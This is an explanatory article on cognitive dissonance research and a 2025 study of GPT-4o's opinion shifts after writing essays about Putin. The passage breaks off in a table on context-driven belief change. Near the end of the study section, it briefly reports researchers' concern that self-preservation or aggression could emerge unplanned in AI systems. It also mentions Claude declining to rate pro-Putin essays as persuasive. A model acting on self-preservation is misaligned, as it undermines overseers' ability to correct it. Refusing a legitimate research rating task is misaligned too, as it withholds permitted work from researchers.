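# Whether the drive for cognitive consistency can emerge from training on human language alone

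## Cognitive consistency in people and how language models are trained

Cognitive consistency is the agreement among a person's attitudes, beliefs and actions, together with the tendency to restore that agreement when it fails. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, often by getting people to argue against their own opinions. For example, a student who opposes higher tuition fees agrees to write an essay in favour of them. Afterwards, she opposes them less than students who did not write such an essay, even though nobody has given her any new information.

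Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people wrote. In 2025 a group of researchers reported that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, showed a pattern similar to cognitive consistency in people, and they concluded that language is sufficient to transmit it. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what cognitive consistency is in people, and psychologists have never agreed on that.

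### Festinger's theory and the one-dollar lie

The American psychologist Leon Festinger published *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* in 1957. He used "cognition" to mean any knowledge or opinion a person has about the world, herself or her own behaviour. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, defines two cognitions as inconsistent when they bear on each other and the opposite of one follows from the other. "I oppose higher fees" and "I wrote in favour of higher fees" are such a pair. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort this conflict causes, and Festinger held that the discomfort motivates people to reduce the conflict. According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020), he thought people could do this by changing one of the cognitions, adding new ones that make their conduct look reasonable, or deciding that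 the matter is unimportant. Experimenters have mostly measured attitude change, which is only one of the ways to reduce dissonance.

Festinger also gave dissonance a size. Let D stand for the sum of the cognitions that clash with some act, and C for the sum of those that fit it, such as the reasons, rewards and threats that led to it. The size of the dissonance then depends on

D / (D + C).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lie's conflict with a person's beliefs has a weight of 3 and her reasons for telling it have a weight of 1. The ratio is 3/(3+1), or 3/4. If she is paid much more, so that her reasons have a weight of 9, the ratio falls to 3/(3+9), or 1/4. The more she is paid, the less dissonance she has to reduce and the less her opinion should change. Her opinion should change most when the payment is just enough to make her lie.

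In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) tested this on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour using one hand to repeatedly fill a tray with twelve spools and empty it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then falsely explained that the study compared people who had no expectations of the tasks with people who had first been told they were enjoyable. He told students in two of the three groups, with rehearsed embarrassment, that the assistant who usually described the tasks as enjoyable had cancelled. He offered students in one group one dollar, and students in the other twenty dollars, to stand in and be on call in future. These students then told a waiting young woman, who worked for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. The control group waited for a few minutes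 without describing the tasks to anyone.

Finally, an interviewer who did not know the student's group, and who seemed to belong to an unrelated survey, asked how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5. The control group's average was −0.45. Students paid twenty dollars averaged −0.05, hardly different from the control group, while those paid one dollar averaged +1.35, significantly higher than both. Intropsych's *Cognitive dissonance* points out that a behaviourist would have expected the twenty-times-larger reward to produce more change. The effect was also specific to what the students had claimed. The groups gave similar answers when asked how much they had learned from the experiment, which nobody had lied about.

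The result is less direct than it sounds in later retellings. Festinger and Carlsmith never measured the same student's opinion before and after the lie, so the "change" is a difference between groups of twenty. They also discarded the data of eleven students, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group, according to their own list. Two of the seven had told the woman that the tasks were boring. Excluding people who would not go along with the lie may have raised the one-dollar average somewhat.

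The psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had already suggested a rival explanation. They had found that people who improvised a speech against their own view moved further towards the speech's position than people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one, and they thought the speakers had persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith therefore recorded the conversations with the waiting woman, and two raters who did not know the payment scored them for content, persuasiveness and time on the subject. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on every measure, so self-persuasion could not explain why the one-dollar students changed more. It could still explain why people who argue for something move towards it at all. This is relevant to language models because after a model writes an essay, the arguments are still in its context when the next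 question arrives.

### The freedom to refuse

Experiments of this type, in which subjects argue for a position and the experimenter then measures their attitude, are now called induced compliance experiments. They were originally called forced compliance experiments, and the change reflects a dispute. In the 1960s Milton Rosenberg ran a version in which the larger payment produced the larger attitude change, as a behaviourist would expect. Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, suspected that his procedure had unintentionally left students little room to refuse.

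They ran two experiments. In the first, forty students wrote essays for a speaker ban, for either 50 cents or $2.50, and only some of them were free to refuse. In the second, the essays defended the idea that a university should act in place of its students' parents. Some students there could still decline once they knew the payment, while others had committed themselves before they heard of it, much as in Rosenberg's study. Kuru (2011), in German seminar slides on the paper, gives the average attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means more agreement with the essay. (The slide for the second experiment labels the scale the other way round, which would contradict the paper's own abstract and is presumably a slip.)

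| Condition | 50 cents | $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, free to refuse | 2.96 | 1.64 |
| Experiment 1, not free to refuse | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| Experiment 2, free to refuse | 3.64 | 2.72 |
| Experiment 2, already committed | 2.68 | 3.46 |

Students who wrote no essay averaged 1.71 in the first experiment and 2.56 in the second. So the small payment changed the attitudes of people who could have refused, and the large payment changed the attitudes of people who could not. Psychologists drew from this what is now called the choice effect, in which attitudes change more when the experimenter tells subjects that the act is free than when he orders it. The table supports this only for the small payment. The reversal at $2.50 is consistent with Festinger's ratio, because good pay also justifies the act and so leaves little dissonance even when students are free to refuse.

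Every average in the table is below the midpoint of 4, so even the students who shifted most still opposed the position they had written in favor of, though less than the other students did.

Later researchers mostly dropped the money and varied only the choice. They told half the subjects that they were free to decline and simply gave the other half the task. This is the version of the experiment that matters for language models, but its result is less certain than textbooks suggest. Buttlar and colleagues describe a large 2024 replication in which writers in the two groups changed their attitudes about equally. Calder, in *Attitude change and attitude attribution*, reports an experiment with 108 women in which a small reward had more effect than a large one only if the women had a choice and their lie had bad consequences. Findings like this led some psychologists to think that people are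 troubled less by contradiction itself than by being to blame for harm.

### Discomfort, inference or self-image

Festinger argued that the one-dollar students changed their minds because noticing the conflict made them uncomfortable. He treated this discomfort like hunger, as an unpleasant state that pushes a person to do something that relieves it, and the student relieves it by changing whatever is easiest to change. A machine that fitted this account would need an internal state that rises when its statements conflict, causes it to change its answers, and falls once the conflict is gone. Whether or not the machine would also have to feel this state, the requirement is hard to verify, because a shift in the answers is not evidence of the state that is supposed to cause it. Other behaviour might provide that evidence. If people are trying to get rid of dissonance, using one method should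 make the others less necessary, so a student who has already dismissed the matter as trivial should have less reason to revise her opinion. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues cite a proposal along these lines, that people use one strategy at a time and choose whichever is available.

Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that psychologists could explain these effects without assuming any discomfort. On his self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would. An observer who sees a man paid twenty dollars to call a dull task fun will attribute the statement to the money, but if the man was paid only one dollar, the observer will conclude that he probably means it. Choice matters for the same reason, because an observer can attribute an essay written under orders to the order rather than to the writer's opinion. Bem supported the theory with experiments in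 which outsiders, working from a description of the procedure, guessed the attitudes that participants had reported. The theory is most plausible where the earlier attitude was weak or vague. A student who has campaigned against fees for a year has little need to infer her opinion from an essay she wrote. Of the four accounts, this one requires the least of a machine. The machine needs a record of what it did and under what circumstances, and it needs to draw the inference that people ordinarily draw from such records. Human writing contains many examples of that inference. The machine does not obviously need a self, since people draw the same inference about anyone's behaviour.

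Elliot Aronson, who had worked with Festinger as a graduate student, held that dissonance arises when people's conduct clashes with what they believe about themselves. On this self-consistency account, the student who called the dull tasks fun is troubled less by the contradiction than by having deceived a stranger for a dollar when he thinks of himself as decent. The account implies that someone with a low opinion of his own honesty would feel less dissonance after the same lie. A machine would need a lasting description of itself that includes standards its conduct could fail to meet. Chatbots do describe themselves as honest and helpful, which is a start, but the description would also have to affect how they respond. Writing an essay that violates the standards should produce a larger shift than writing one that merely contradicts an earlier answer.

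Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory holds that people want to think well of themselves overall, rather than to be consistent. Changing an attitude is one way to restore that self-regard, but other ways should work as well. A student who has just reflected on something she values, unrelated to fees, could then leave the contradiction unresolved. The counterpart in a language model would be a general estimate of its own worth that one act lowers and an unrelated act restores, though it is hard to say what that estimate would be. A behavioural test is easier to describe. The model would write about an unrelated value after the essay, and researchers would check whether the shift in its attitude shrinks. They would need to compare this with neutral writing of the same length, because any text between the essay and the question might weaken the essay's influence.

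Some psychologists think the later theories made the subject too narrow. *Cognitive Consistency and Social Information Processing* (2012) presents inconsistency as far more basic to thinking and reasoning than the reinterpretations of Festinger allow. On this view, a contradiction matters primarily because part of it must be false, so anyone who wants to get things right has a reason to attend to it, regardless of their self-image. A system that could follow a story or check a proof would also need some sensitivity to contradiction. That would be a kind of cognitive consistency, though very different from the change of attitude in the student who comes to like the pegs.

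### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce text, a computer picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the function again.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The developers take a very large body of mostly human text, such as web pages, books, forum threads and computer code, and have the model predict each next token from the tokens before it. Wherever it gave the actual next token a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make that probability a little higher. More exactly, the procedure reduces the average of

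−log p(next token | all the tokens before it),

a penalty that is zero when the model was certain of the right token and grows without limit as the probability it gave that token approaches zero. There is no separate instruction to learn grammar, or geography, or how people behave. Whatever regularity in the text helps with prediction lowers the penalty, and the weights tend to absorb it.

Human consistency is presumably one such regularity. Someone who has defended a policy for three paragraphs usually goes on defending it in the fourth, and people who volunteer for a cause tend to speak well of it afterwards. To predict such texts well, a model has to make the consistent continuation more probable than the inconsistent one. This is the simplest way language could transmit the pattern. It involves no discomfort, but it does not rule out that a model good enough at predicting people acquires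 something more.

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues text and has no settled character. Given a question about tuition fees, it might produce an answer or more questions, as on an exam paper. Given a different opening, it will produce a protester's leaflet or a treasurer's memorandum equally well. It is not clear that the model has any view of its own about fees.

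Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example dialogues so that it responds to requests. They may also have people compare pairs of answers and then adjust the weights towards the type of answer people prefer, or they may reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The resulting assistant has a recognisable manner, refers to itself as "I", and gives fairly steady views when asked. Post-training may also add a second source of consistency. A person comparing two answers will probably prefer the one that is consistent with itself and with what the assistant has just said, in which case the training rewards consistency directly. GPT-4o and the other chatbots that the public uses are post-trained models.

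After training, a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but the text in its context window changes. The context window is all the text the model can take into account when it produces its next word, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier answers. If the model has written an essay, the essay appears there in the same form as anyone else's text, apart from markers that show whose turn it was. If the user then asks for an opinion on the essay's subject, the model computes its answer from text that includes the essay.

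The comparison with the student who opposes fees needs some care because writing the essay changes her brain, and perhaps her opinion, but doesn't change a model's weights. A new conversation with the model starts without any trace of the essay, unless a memory feature copies old text into it. "Attitude change" in a model is a difference between its answers after one text and its answers after another.

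### One claim, four questions

The claim that language is sufficient to transmit the drive for consistency combines several claims, some of which could be true and others false. A model's responses might really shift after it writes an essay, and this might be entirely due to training on human text, but the shift could still reflect only the influence of whatever the model has just processed rather than a drive for consistency.

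The first step is to test whether language models show the pattern, by comparing models that wrote for a position with models that wrote against it or about something else. This takes many runs because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Any shift toward the position should persist when the topic and wording change. To closely parallel induced compliance, it should also depend on whether the model was given a choice about writing.

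Another question is whether the pattern depends on the model's own conduct or would appear with any text. Carry-over is the influence of earlier text in the context window on later answers, whoever wrote that text. An authorship effect is any extra influence the text has because the model wrote it, or is told that it did. Janis and King addressed the human version of this question by comparing people who improvised a speech with people who only listened to it. The comparison is easy with a model, since one can paste the same essay into the conversation under someone else's name. All four psychological explanations concern what people do after their own acts, so they would have little bearing on a pattern produced by carry-over alone.

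If training on human language is enough to produce the pattern, a base model should show it. If the pattern appears only after post-training, the developers' preferences and rewards helped produce it. Human language also includes sixty years of textbooks about the one-dollar experiment, so a model may have learned what psychologists expect people to do rather than how people behave, and its answers could look the same in either case.

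Lastly, a system can be regularly consistent without having a drive for consistency, if it does nothing about inconsistencies when they arise. In Festinger's theory, people act to reduce inconsistency by changing an opinion, finding an excuse or deciding that the matter was never important, and if one way fails, they try another. For a language model to have a drive in this sense, its answers would have to do more than agree with the text before them. Inconsistency itself would have to make the model try to remove it, by different means in different circumstances, and the model would have to stop trying once the inconsistency was gone.

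## The GPT-4o essay experiment

The claim that language alone can transmit the drive for consistency comes from two experiments on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked what it thought of him. Steven Lehr led the work with Mahzarin Banaji, a social psychologist at Harvard.

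Lehr and colleagues published the article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2025, four months after the preprint. They changed "cognitive consistency" in the title to "cognitive dissonance". This is a stronger description, because dissonance in Festinger's sense is a discomfort, and neither experiment measured discomfort. The abstract did not change. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, gives the same numbers of conversations for the published version as the preprint does, 150 in Study 1 and 900 in Study 2. The detailed figures below are from the preprint.

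### One conversation

Each conversation opened with a cover story in which the researchers said they were preparing materials for a future study and wanted essays presenting Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They told the model, "You can freely choose which type of essay to write", but added that they already had a few essays against Putin and needed more in his favour. Then they asked for about 600 words arguing for either view. In another group of conversations, they said instead that they were short of essays against him. Psychologists use this kind of request with human subjects because it steers nearly everyone towards one essay while letting them feel that they chose it. In a control group, the model wrote about the normal distribution.

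After the model finished the essay, the researchers thanked it and asked it to rate Putin as an "unrelated task". They asked it not to base its answers on the prior task and to give its true perceptions, drawing on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. They were worried about the simple alternative explanation that a model that had just been asked to praise Putin might infer that the user likes him and answer accordingly.

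The researchers asked GPT-4o four questions about Putin: how good a leader he is overall, how positive or negative he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary or short-sighted he is. The model answered on scales from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point, and could give fractional values. After saving each answer, the researchers used ChatGPT's editing feature to replace the question with the next one, which removed the old question and its answer from the context window. All four answers therefore followed the same essay without influencing one another, which would be impossible with human participants because they remember their earlier answers.

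The researchers typed the prompts into the ChatGPT website by hand. For Study 1, two of them used three paid accounts between 14 and 20 October 2024 and collected 50 conversations for each type of essay. They switched off ChatGPT's memory feature so that no conversation could influence a later one. In pilot studies they had noticed that the model's ratings drifted. On a particular day, for example, it might rate Putin lower overall in one account. They therefore ran the conversations in sets, one for each condition, on the same day and in the same account, to spread the drift evenly across conditions. OpenAI chooses the model version and background instructions that the website uses, and can change both, so nobody can now rerun these conversations with exactly the same setup.

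If the model refused part of the task, such as writing the essay, the researchers discarded the conversation and restarted it. They say this was rare. In Study 2, they later found one case where someone had asked the rating questions even though the model had refused to write the essay. They reran that set in January 2025, and the pattern of results did not change. A few refusals among hundreds of conversations should matter less than the exclusions in Festinger and Carlsmith's much smaller experiment.

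The model gave a number and also explained it in words, and the two occasionally disagreed. For example, it might describe Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him 3.5. After seeing the data, the researchers decided to score the words and the numbers separately and to use the average of the two in their main analyses. Two coders gave the words a different score from the number only when the model had used the scale's own labels and these clearly contradicted the number. The researchers reported results for all three scores, and the main findings hold in each, which reduces the concern that they chose a scoring method that favoured the result they hoped for.

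Finally, they combined the four questions into one score. They standardised each question by subtracting its average across all the conversations in the study and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. They then combined the results and standardised the total in the same way. A score of 0 is therefore the study average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation more favourable to Putin. The score does not show whether the model's opinion of him was good or bad overall.

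### Ratings after the essay

In Study 1, the model's ratings averaged −0.002 after the essay on the normal distribution, 1.035 after an essay for Putin and −1.033 after an essay against him. The ratings moved towards the essay's position by about the same amount in both directions, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the essay.

Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups. Compared with the control group, d was 2.16 for the favourable essays and 1.80 for the critical ones. Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are much larger than those in experiments on people, where a d of 2 would be extraordinary.

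The model's shift looks less impressive beside the human one when both are measured in points on the scale. According to *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, an article from Harvard's news service, the model rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a favourable essay than after choosing to write a critical one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. If the control group lies about halfway between, one essay moved the leadership rating by roughly three quarters of a point. In the first experiment by Linder, Cooper and Jones, students who wrote for 50 cents, though free to refuse, ended up 1.25 points away from students who wrote nothing, also on a seven-point scale. The topics and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the model's shift does not look superhuman. Its d is so large mainly because d divides the shift by the spread of the ratings,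 and repeated runs of one model on one prompt differ much less than students do.

In the first pilot study, the model rated Putin's leadership at 3.98 after the control essay, almost exactly "neither good nor bad". Subjects in induced compliance experiments usually write against a view they already hold, but a model that rates Putin as neutral contradicts little whichever essay it writes. Festinger's theory would therefore predict weak dissonance, while Bem's could easily explain the result. Carry-over would produce the same result without either theory.

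### Choice and no choice

Lehr and colleagues designed Study 2 to separate human-like consistency from carry-over. They publicly registered the plan on 21 October 2024 and collected 900 conversations over the next eleven days, 150 in each of six conditions. Half the conversations used the request from Study 1, which offered the model a free choice. In the other half, they told the model it must write a particular essay and ended with a sentence such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." They also used free and ordered versions of the request for the control essays, which were about the normal distribution. The two requests differ in more than the offer of choice, which complicates the result.

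The table gives the average standardised scores from the preprint. The last two rows give the difference from the control group in the same column.

| | With choice | Without choice |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for Putin | 1.241 | 0.846 |
| Essay on the normal distribution | 0.005 | −0.100 |
| Essay against Putin | −1.081 | −0.913 |
| Shift after an essay for Putin | +1.236 | +0.946 |
| Shift after an essay against Putin | −1.086 | −0.813 |

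An essay for Putin raised the score by 1.241 − 0.005 = 1.236 when GPT-4o was offered a choice and by 0.846 − (−0.100) = 0.946 when it was not, a difference of 0.290. The same calculation for essays against Putin gives 1.086 − 0.813 = 0.273, so choice added about 0.28 to the effect in either direction.

Lehr and colleagues describe the effect as "sharply amplified" by choice, and an increase of about a third is not small. But when the model was simply ordered to write, the shift was still about three quarters as large as when it had a choice (77 per cent for the favourable essays, 0.946/1.236, and 75 per cent for the critical ones, 0.813/1.086). Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual, since they expect little or no change from people who had no choice, and that carry-over may explain it.

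The extra quarter is unlikely to be chance. The test for whether choice enlarged the shift gave P < 0.001 for essays in favour of Putin and P = 0.005 for essays against him, where P is the probability of a difference at least this large if choice had no effect. Compared directly, the essay groups look more lopsided, with scores differing between the two columns by 0.395 after favourable essays but only 0.168 after critical ones. With the numerical answers alone, the smaller difference falls just short of the conventional threshold for significance. The gaps are uneven because the control score was also 0.105 higher with choice, although a freely chosen essay on the bell curve should have no bearing on Putin. Judging from the spread of the scores, that difference is about 1.8 standard errors and could be chance. If it is real, the wording of the request affected the ratings independently of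 the position the model had defended.

The choice effect looks less regular in the twelve pilots than in Study 2, where it appeared after both favourable and critical essays. Lehr and colleagues report that most pilots supported their results, while a few, especially those with weaker versions of the manipulation, supported them less clearly. In the first pilot, which covered only overall leadership, the model rated Putin at 2.10 after choosing to write against him and 2.88 after being ordered to, a large difference. After favourable essays, it rated him at 5.14 with choice and 5.24 without, so there was no choice effect. In the second pilot, on whether Putin is visionary, the effect also appeared mainly after critical essays.

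Lehr told Dolan that he had expected only carry-over and that the group almost left choice out of the early pilots. Because the effect had already appeared in those pilots, the researchers had reason to expect it in Study 2, which used a larger sample and a plan fixed in advance. Study 2 is therefore better evidence than a surprise in a single experiment would have been.

The first pilot also gives some idea of how much the instruction to disregard the essay mattered. The pilot did not yet include it, and the gap in leadership ratings between favourable and critical essays was 3.04 points in the choice condition, about twice the 1.5 points that Harvard gives for the finished experiment. The researchers also made other changes after the pilot, including to the wording of the request and the memory setting, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. Still, the model's answers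 probably depended a good deal on whether the user appeared to want the essay taken into account.

### Were the freely chosen essays better?

GPT-4o's ratings might have moved further when it had a choice simply because it wrote more persuasive essays in that condition. To check this, Lehr and colleagues gave all 600 essays about Putin to Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Claude rated how good a leader the writer seemed to think Putin was, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear it was, and how satisfying it would be to a reader who shared the writer's view. The researchers had wanted to ask directly about persuasiveness, but Claude would not rate favourable essays about Putin as persuasive.

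The favourable essays written with choice were slightly more positive about Putin than those written without it (6.41 against 6.28 on the seven-point scale), which could explain why they shifted GPT-4o's ratings of him more. But the critical essays were also slightly more positive with choice (1.14 against 1.04), so they should have shifted its ratings less, yet they shifted them more. Lehr and colleagues then estimated the effect of choice again while holding Claude's ratings of the essays constant. Choice had widened the gap in GPT-4o's ratings between the two essay types by 0.563, the sum of the 0.290 and 0.273 calculated above. With Claude's ratings held constant, it widened the gap by 0.528, only 6 per cent less.

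This makes an obvious difference in quality unlikely, though the check can only correct for differences that appear in Claude's ratings. Claude gave nearly every essay close to full marks for clarity, with averages between 6.87 and 6.97 out of 7, so there was very little variation in clarity to control for. The essays could also differ in ways the four questions don't cover, such as how often the writer hedges. A more direct test would be to place an identical essay after both requests and see whether GPT-4o's ratings still differ.

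When GPT-4o was given a free choice and a hint that the researchers needed essays praising Putin, Claude rated the writer's apparent view of him at 6.55 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so none of the 150 essays can have attacked him. The critical essays are just as uniform. Either the model followed the hint every time, or the researchers treated the exceptions as refusals and ran them again. Human subjects mostly go along with such hints too, and the theories require only that they feel free. In the model's case, "choice" means that the wording of the request offered one.

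### Other leaders and other models

Harvard reports that replications with essays about the Chinese president Xi Jinping and the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah el-Sisi confirmed the result, but gives no figures. Like Putin, both men are long-serving authoritarian heads of state, about whom a chatbot may well give a guarded, mixed assessment that is easy to shift in either direction. The effect might be much weaker on a question the model answers firmly, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

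Independent evidence exists mainly for Study 1. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated it three times on the same model and again found that the ratings followed the essay. They attribute this to ordinary sensitivity to context, an interpretation that Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject in *Reply to Cummins et al*. The experiments by Cummins and colleagues varied who had written the essay but did not compare giving the model a choice with giving it orders. The evidence for the choice effect, on which most of the argument depends, therefore comes almost entirely from the original group.

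GPT-4o is now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the full experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. Lehr himself told Dolan that the effect might be specific to GPT-4o. Some related work covers other models but addresses different questions. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) gave GPT-4o and four other models, including LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, contradictory or changing prompts and looked for hedging, excessive justification or sudden changes of position. This tested how the models handled contradictions given to them, and they did not write essays.

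*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated people, run by a language model, whose decisions follow rules taken from Festinger's, Aronson's or Bem's theory. A simpler "Minimal" actor showed no attitude change in any condition, which suggests that whether a language model shows this kind of change depends on how researchers set it up. This counts only weakly against the GPT-4o result, because simulating a character in a story is different from answering for itself as an assistant.

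### From ratings to a claim about language

Lehr and colleagues argue that one might expect GPT-4o's view of a politician as famous as Putin to be stable, because its training text must have contained a great deal for and against him, and writing 600 words removes none of it from the model's weights. The ratings did move, but they had predicted some movement from carry-over, which they call a context window effect, and they accept that this effect could explain the movement in Study 1.

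They then argue that carry-over should be the same whether the model chose which essay to write or was told. Since the shift was larger with choice, and essay quality did not explain the difference, they conclude that at least part of the result is an analogue of human consistency. This is the most important step in the argument, but it applies only to the quarter of the shift that choice adds, and it needs more support than they give it. The words that offer a choice are in the context window along with the essay. Those words could change how the model uses the essay without anything resembling a human response to having a choice.

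"Kernels of Selfhood" argues that choice matters in people because a chosen act reflects on the person who chose it, and that every major theory of consistency assumes a self for the act to reflect on. If choice also affects GPT-4o's answers, the paper argues, something in the model must play the role of that self. It concludes that GPT-4o has developed "kernels" of a human-like motivational drive toward consistency, along with a functional analogue of the human sense of self.

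The researchers use strong wording but set limits on it. They deny that the results show consciousness or free will, or that GPT-4o experiences dissonance or perceives itself as people do. They think the most likely explanation is an emergent mimicry of human characteristics, and they say that nobody yet knows how closely it matches the mechanisms in people. These disclaimers rule out the reading that GPT-4o felt discomfort after praising Putin. They also fit awkwardly with the word "drive", because the experiment measured only the results of a drive, which a system could mimic without having one. Lehr was more careful when he spoke to Dolan of behaviours consistent with drives, and of the possibility that drives might emerge.

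OpenAI did not intend to build this pattern into the model, which learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so Lehr and colleagues reason that any such characteristic must be "at least partly rooted within language". They argue that a machine may be able to acquire a human-like drive without evolving it, if human text contains enough of the drive's pattern for the machine to learn. This is their reply to writers who hold that AI systems will not acquire such drives because they never faced the evolutionary pressures that produced ours. They also think this bears on safety, since self-preservation or aggression might arise in the same unplanned way.

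They add that language cannot be necessary for consistency, because other researchers have found similar effects in monkeys and rats. They conclude, however, that language is sufficient to transmit the pattern to AI models. Lehr told Dolan that such behaviour could arise "from training on human language alone".

The premise that the pattern is partly rooted in language doesn't support the conclusion that language alone can produce it. Something else may also have been needed, most obviously post-training, and Lehr and colleagues tested only the finished assistant, not a base model.

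## How earlier text in a conversation shapes later answers, and whether authorship matters

Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated Putin more favourably after writing a positive essay about him. Carry-over, the influence of earlier text on later answers, could account for most of that shift. Models show carry-over because most of the documents they learn from have a single author with stable opinions, so the earlier text is evidence about the later text.

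### Inferring the writer

People on the web contradict each other on nearly every subject, but a single article or review seldom contradicts itself. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that to predict such text well, a model has to infer what sort of person probably wrote the words so far. He imagines a model that is partway through a sentence about the best evidence for some claim about rutabagas and happens to generate "sentient" as the next word. Hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, but to continue plausibly, the model now has to predict what else a person who believed it would say.

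An ideal predictor of this kind would follow the formula

p(answer | context) = Σ p(answer | z) · p(z | context),

where the sum runs over all the possible writers z. The factor p(z | context) is the probability that the text so far came from writer z, and p(answer | z) is the probability that this writer would give the answer in question.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 30 per cent of the possible writers favour Putin. A writer who favours him produces a favourable essay with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't produces it with probability 0.2, perhaps as a school exercise. Once a favourable essay is in the context, the probability that its writer favours Putin is

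(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

Now suppose that writers who favour him give him a high rating 80 per cent of the time, and other writers do so 10 per cent of the time. Before the essay, the probability of a high rating is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Afterwards it is 0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.1, or about 0.56. If the essay had been critical, the probability would have fallen to about 0.14. The predicted rating shifts in the same direction as the essay, as GPT-4o's ratings did, although no part of the calculation represents discomfort or a wish to be consistent.

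The formula makes the simplifying assumption that once the writer is known, the context contains no further information about the answer. A real essay also contains facts and arguments that might sway any writer. At best, a model's internal state functions like a list of possible writers and their probabilities, since no model has an explicit list.

Andreas showed on a small scale that training can produce such a state. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single author, without indicating who had written which. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 per cent were consistent with the first type, 33 per cent with the second, and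 36 per cent only with the third. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. The state also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for articles by A-type authors, the network produced A-type statements 89 per cent of the time.

He also describes a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units still predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit at an extreme value.

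Real models do this unevenly. Andreas quotes a passage generated by a version of GPT-3 in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, then remembers that her mother always made it for her when she was a child. He concludes that if a model is trained on text by people who disagree, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to hold beliefs. It has beliefs only in the sense that the writer it is currently imitating has them.

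### Errors, debates and long books

A model's earlier answer can lead it to make claims that it would otherwise reject. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues built three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then supported with a false explanation. Shown the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. The models often had the knowledge to avoid the false explanation, but gave it anyway because the wrong answer was already in the text. This resembles a person defending a mistake, but it is also what training to predict human text should produce, since people who have just given an answer usually go on to support it.

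This tendency is not obviously weaker in better models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examines models of the open Qwen3 family with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). The risk of an unsupported claim was higher directly after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.28 at the small end of the range and 2.85 at the large end. Part of this reflects hard topics, on which a model gets many things wrong in a row, so the paper also looks at only the responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, where the model knew at least something about the topic. The ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71. That control is fairly rough, because a model can know one part of a topic and not another, so some of the remaining clustering may be due to ignorance.

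Earlier text also changes models' opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context window with text, and asked the question again. In some tasks, another model tried to change their minds. Pairs of models from different companies debated 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would accept and the other refuse, or one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other. In the remaining tasks, the model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, or researched the subject on the web, with nobody arguing against it. The researchers compared its answers to 51 survey questions on matters such as gun control before and after these tasks.

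The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed. The persuasion column is for persuaders who relied on information. Geng and colleagues did not use Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in the debates.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
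| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

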